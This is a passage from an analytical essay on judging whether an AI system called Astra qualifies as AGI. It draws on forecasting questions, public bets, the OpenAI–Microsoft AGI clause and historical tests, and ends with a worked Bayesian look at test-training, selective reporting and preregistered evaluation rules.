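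Narayanan's account of slow change allows one exception, for something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. Recursive self-improvement would still be a different milestone from AGI, since a machine might be able to improve AI but do little else.

The economist Basil Halperin suggests checking the economic side by watching real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports his rule of thumb that each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about a point to real rates. If investors believed the company leaders who talk of 10% growth, real rates would be near 10%. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra's release hardly moved them. Halperin also cites a study by two MIT economists that found that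 long-term US Treasury yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a point around major model releases.

So investors don't seem to expect an explosion of growth. This is only weak evidence about Astra's intelligence, because an investor could think that Astra is an AGI but still expect low rates because they agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that adoption will be slow.

### Two questions for forecasters

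Some people wrote down criteria for AGI before any machine came close to meeting them, which makes the criteria harder to adjust afterwards. Anthony (2020) posted the best-known question with such criteria, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, on the forecasting site Metaculus. An early copy of it, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, lists four conditions that a typical college-educated person could easily meet. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, thought that machines had met three of them, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026).

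| Condition | Model that Mollick credits |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a text-only Turing test at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize | GPT-4.5 |
| Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to | GPT-3 |
| Reach the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | GPT-4 |
| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with under 100 hours of play | None |

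The tally lists three different models, but the question requires a single system, unified enough to explain its reasoning on a mathematics problem, for example, or describe what is happening while it plays the game. A newer model could probably meet the first three conditions in spirit. But a model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams, which exceeds the limit for training data, so a strict judge could fail it even if it solves the exam easily. If people disagree about a result, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote.

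In 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was 3 September 2027, which seems late for four things that most graduates find easy. Some of the delay probably reflects doubt that anyone will bother to run the tests and prove that one system meets every condition.

Metaculus also has a harder question. According to a copy on the Longterm Wiki, the system must have general robotic abilities and reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can send pictures and sound and try hard to unmask it. It must also assemble a complicated model car from instructions, do well in dozens of exam subjects and solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews. "At least some humans" can meet these conditions, so the standard is closer to a composite of many people than to a typical graduate. A machine could have general intelligence for years without resolving this question because it lacked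 the dexterity to assemble the car.

Between October 2025 and the 2026 forecast, the median date for the harder question moved from June 2033 to November 2030, while the median for the easier one moved by only six weeks. If forecasters had simply become more optimistic about machines, both dates should have moved a lot. The small change in the easier question's date fits the idea that it depends largely on paperwork.

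### Two bets

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would have passed the Turing test by 2029. The stake is $20,000, which goes to a charity connected with the winner, according to Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), *Bet 1*. The rules in Kurzweil (2002), *A wager on the Turing test*, are much stricter than those of the test GPT-4.5 passed, which used five-minute chats with undergraduates. Three judges each spend two hours questioning each candidate, one computer and three people. The computer must fool at least two judges and be ranked at least as human as two of the three people.

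Kurzweil could have claimed an easy win in 2014, after the chatbot Eugene Goostman supposedly passed the Turing test. Instead, he published a transcript showing the program's weaknesses. *How hard should the Turing test be?*, an article from that July, reports that he expected a long period of dubious claims that machines had passed. Barnett (2020) posted the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* on Metaculus, and by October 2025 forecasters there gave an 85% chance that a machine would pass under the bet's rules in time.

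Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, made a much broader bet in December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and both men agree that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

| Who can do them, according to Marcus and Brundage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, know when to laugh and summarise it without spoilers or inventions; answer questions about a new novel that go beyond its literal text; write engaging short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality with no invented facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it |
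| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases; reliably produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language |
| The most able people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

Under the terms of Marcus and Brundage's bet, the machine must write the books and screenplays and make the discoveries with little or no human involvement. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but ten completely separate systems don't count. A panel of judges will decide, and may credit an ability that nobody has demonstrated if demonstrating it would take no more than about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Marcus and Brundage expect the machine to convert the proofs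 in 20 papers from different areas of mathematics without failing on any. They left out robotics, partly so that the bet wouldn't depend on hardware.

Marcus pays $2,000 if he loses and Brundage pays $20,000 if he loses, so Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average. On the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, the 54 people who had made forecasts by January 2025 gave Brundage a 17% chance.

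A machine that did everything expected of ordinary adults and experts would score only six. To reach eight, it would also have to do two of the four tasks reserved for the most able people alive, and hardly anyone can do even one of those. Marcus and Brundage are right that a score of eight would be strong evidence of generality, but a score of seven, or even four, would be poor evidence against it. Few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, so the list is too demanding for Roytburg's purpose, which is to make the standard of a "well-educated adult" concrete.

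In September, Marcus credited Astra with one or two of the tasks. Later results are most relevant to the task on proofs, since Claude helped write a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a computer could check. That is harder in one way than what the bet requires but easier in another, because the judges want other people's papers converted into that form reliably. AI systems found the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture with little human involvement, but the judges would have to decide whether a theorem about quantum computing is a paradigm-shifting scientific discovery. Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 counts towards the video-game task, though that task covers "almost any" game, a much wider range than small puzzle games.

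### The contract that needed an answer

For several years, a good deal of money depended on whether OpenAI had built an AGI. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only its "pre-AGI" technology to the company. The definition in OpenAI's charter, based on economically valuable work, was too vague for a contract. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, cites a report that a 2023 agreement instead defined AGI as systems that could generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. This definition doesn't require general intelligence, so a system that was only good at selling advertisements could meet it.

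In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had AGI (OpenAI 2025). Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft, Microsoft's exclusive rights to sell access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI and Microsoft had a reason to deny it, so it made sense to bring in outsiders. But the announcement named no experts and gave no criteria. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* raised the question of how the panel would decide, which was never explained to the public.

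OpenAI (2026) announced in April that its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. The announcement mentions no panel, and Willison concludes that the clause is no longer in effect. If he is right, Brockman's talk of an AGI era just over four months later had no effect on what OpenAI owed Microsoft, and nobody had to check it. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a declaration of AGI has no consequences for businesses is therefore truer now than in May 2025, when they made it, because Microsoft could then have lost a lot from such a declaration.

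### Astra and the historical tests

In September 2026, the AGI Society compared Astra against tests that researchers have proposed since 1950, and noted that none is generally accepted. Toby Walsh told Information Age that there will probably never be a single test, because of the word "general".

Astra's clearest pass is on ARC-AGI-3. By Marcus's count, it falls well short on his and Brundage's ten tasks, but the judges haven't ruled.

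The society cites only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test, and Astra would not necessarily get the same results. GPT-4.5 passed the imitation game when instructed to adopt a persona and failed without that instruction, so success depends on the instructions as well as the model.

The Lovelace test, which Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed in 2001, requires a machine to produce something that its designers can't explain through its design. It is hard to apply to a language model because the result depends on what counts as an explanation. Engineers can't explain in detail how a model translates a sentence, so almost anything it writes might pass if the test requires that much detail. Nothing would pass if it were enough for them to say that they trained the model to predict text.

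Many of Astra's other results are neither passes nor failures. Using tools, it scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, but nobody had said beforehand what score would show general intelligence. The society also notes that researchers haven't directly tested Astra on some of the abilities proposed as signs of general intelligence. Older proposals on its list include the coffee test, the robot student test and the Piaget-MacGyver Room, in which a machine must solve improvised problems with whatever objects are in the room. Astra's low score with a simulated robot doesn't suggest that it would do well at making coffee.

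### Whether the goalposts have moved

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people redraw the boundary of "real" intelligence whenever a machine crosses it. Scientific American gives the example of chess, which people treated as a sign of thinking until Deep Blue won in 1997, then gave much less weight. A friend of the article's author thinks most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, and he may well be right.

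People can have good reasons to abandon a criterion. They valued chess as a sign of planning and judgement that would be useful elsewhere, but Deep Blue could not plan or use judgement outside chess. Its victory showed that chess tests something narrower than people had thought. But suppose someone said in 2015 that a machine would be intelligent if it could answer questions about any text. Models now do that, and they also summarise, translate and explain the text. If this person now calls that mere pattern-matching but can't name any ability the models lack, they have abandoned their criterion without a good reason.

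When a machine passes a test, a judge can therefore ask what the machine still can't do, and whether people expected passing the test to show that it could. The judge can also check whether critics treat failure by the same standard as success. A critic who says that a machine's win at chess proves nothing can't consistently count bad chess against a machine.

What people said before the result also matters. ARC Prize didn't change its standard when it declined to call Astra an AGI, since it had said at the launch that a top score wouldn't be proof. But Astra disproved ARC Prize's prediction that machines would keep needing more actions than people, and ARC Prize acknowledged the result as a material milestone. Someone who shared that prediction should now rate machines' abilities more highly, even if they still don't call Astra an AGI.

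Marcus has a fairly good defence against the accusation, which people often make, that he moves the goalposts. He wrote down his ten tasks in 2024 and applied the same ten to Astra. When he objected that Claude needed a mathematician's guidance to prove the Riemann hypothesis, he was relying on the bet's existing condition that discoveries involve little or no human help.

Enthusiasts can also change their standards for AGI, by making them easier to meet. In March, Huang's standard was an agent that could create a billion-dollar company. Roytburg notes that Huang didn't mention this standard when he declared in September that AGI had arrived. Nobody has shown that Astra could meet it. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* (2026), analysts at the consulting firm Forrester say that Astra meets a definition they had published 13 months earlier, and that they would rather accept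 the result than extend the definition. This is a better approach because, although others can reject the definition, Forrester didn't choose it to fit Astra.

### How far one pass should move a judge

Suppose a judge gives a new machine a 20% chance of being general. General machines pass a certain test 90% of the time, and narrow ones 30% of the time. Out of 1,000 such machines, 200 would be general and 800 narrow.

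| | General machines that pass | Narrow machines that pass | Chance that a machine that passes is general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has trained for the test | 180 of 200 | 240 of 800 | 180 of 420, or 43% |
| Developers have trained for the test | 180 of 200 | 640 of 800 | 180 of 820, or 22% |

If machines have had no special training for the test, a pass raises the judge's estimate that a machine is general from 20% to 43%. If training lets 80% of narrow machines pass, a pass raises the estimate only to 22%. The general machines are just as capable, but passing now does little to distinguish them from narrow ones.

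Training for the test also makes failure less informative, though the effect is smaller. Without training, 20 general machines and 560 narrow ones fail, so a machine that fails has about a 3% chance of being general. With training, that chance is 11%. A failure may also have nothing to do with intelligence. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* warns that test-takers can look stupid because they don't know the procedure or can't see the material well.

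Suppose the machine has passed the untrained test and now takes another, which general machines again pass 90% of the time. A second pass adds much evidence that the machine is general only if few of the 240 narrow machines that passed the first test would also pass the second.

| Narrow machines that pass again | Chance of being general after two passes |
|---|---|
| 30%, because the tests are unrelated | 69% |
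| 60%, because the tests partly overlap | 53% |
| 90%, because the tests need the same skills | 43% |

In the last row, the second test adds no evidence. Scores on existing benchmarks are strongly correlated across models, and most of the benchmarks consist of written problems, so ten passes may provide little more evidence than two or three. Someone who treated the ten tests as unrelated would multiply the odds by three for each pass and become more than 99.99% certain. Three tests of different kinds, such as one on a film, one in a stockroom and one with an invented game, would together provide more evidence than ten written exams.

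Selective reporting causes the same kind of mistake. A narrow machine that takes 20 unrelated tests, with a 30% chance of passing each, will pass about six. If its developer publishes only those six, the machine appears to pass everything. A general machine would have passed about 18 of the 20, so a judge needs to know how many tests the machine took.

### Fixing the rules beforehand

Most of these problems are easier to avoid before a test than to correct afterwards. Suppose examiners define general intelligence as the ability to learn a wide range of unfamiliar tasks, given some teaching and practice. They could choose twelve tasks with little in common, such as running the stockroom of a company with odd rules, learning an invented language from a tutor, and repairing an unfamiliar machine through a remote-controlled arm.

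They would then recruit perhaps 100 ordinary adults and have each person attempt all twelve tasks, so that the machine isn't compared with a composite of the best performers. The people and the machine would get the same teaching, time and notes. A person would also operate the arm, to check that the hardware isn't the obstacle. The developer would have to hand over the finished model and its harness before the examiners invented the tasks, and nobody could adjust either until the testing ended.

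The threshold should be based on how many of the twelve tasks people learn, not on a perfect score. If a typical adult has a 75% chance of learning each task, and the tasks are unrelated, adults will learn nine on average and only about 3% will learn all twelve. A machine that learns nine has then matched a typical adult. The examiners could also announce several thresholds, such as the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the adults, and record when a machine first reaches each. This would track a gradual transition, and anyone who needs a single date could choose one of the three.

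The examiners should also say in advance what would make them withdraw a positive verdict, because withdrawing it will be much easier if they have already promised to do so. Grounds might include finding close copies of the tasks in the training data, or learning that someone on the developer's staff had steered the model during the test. The examiners should plan a second round with the same model and twelve new tasks. If the model learned ten tasks in March but only four of the new ones in June, they should withdraw the verdict.
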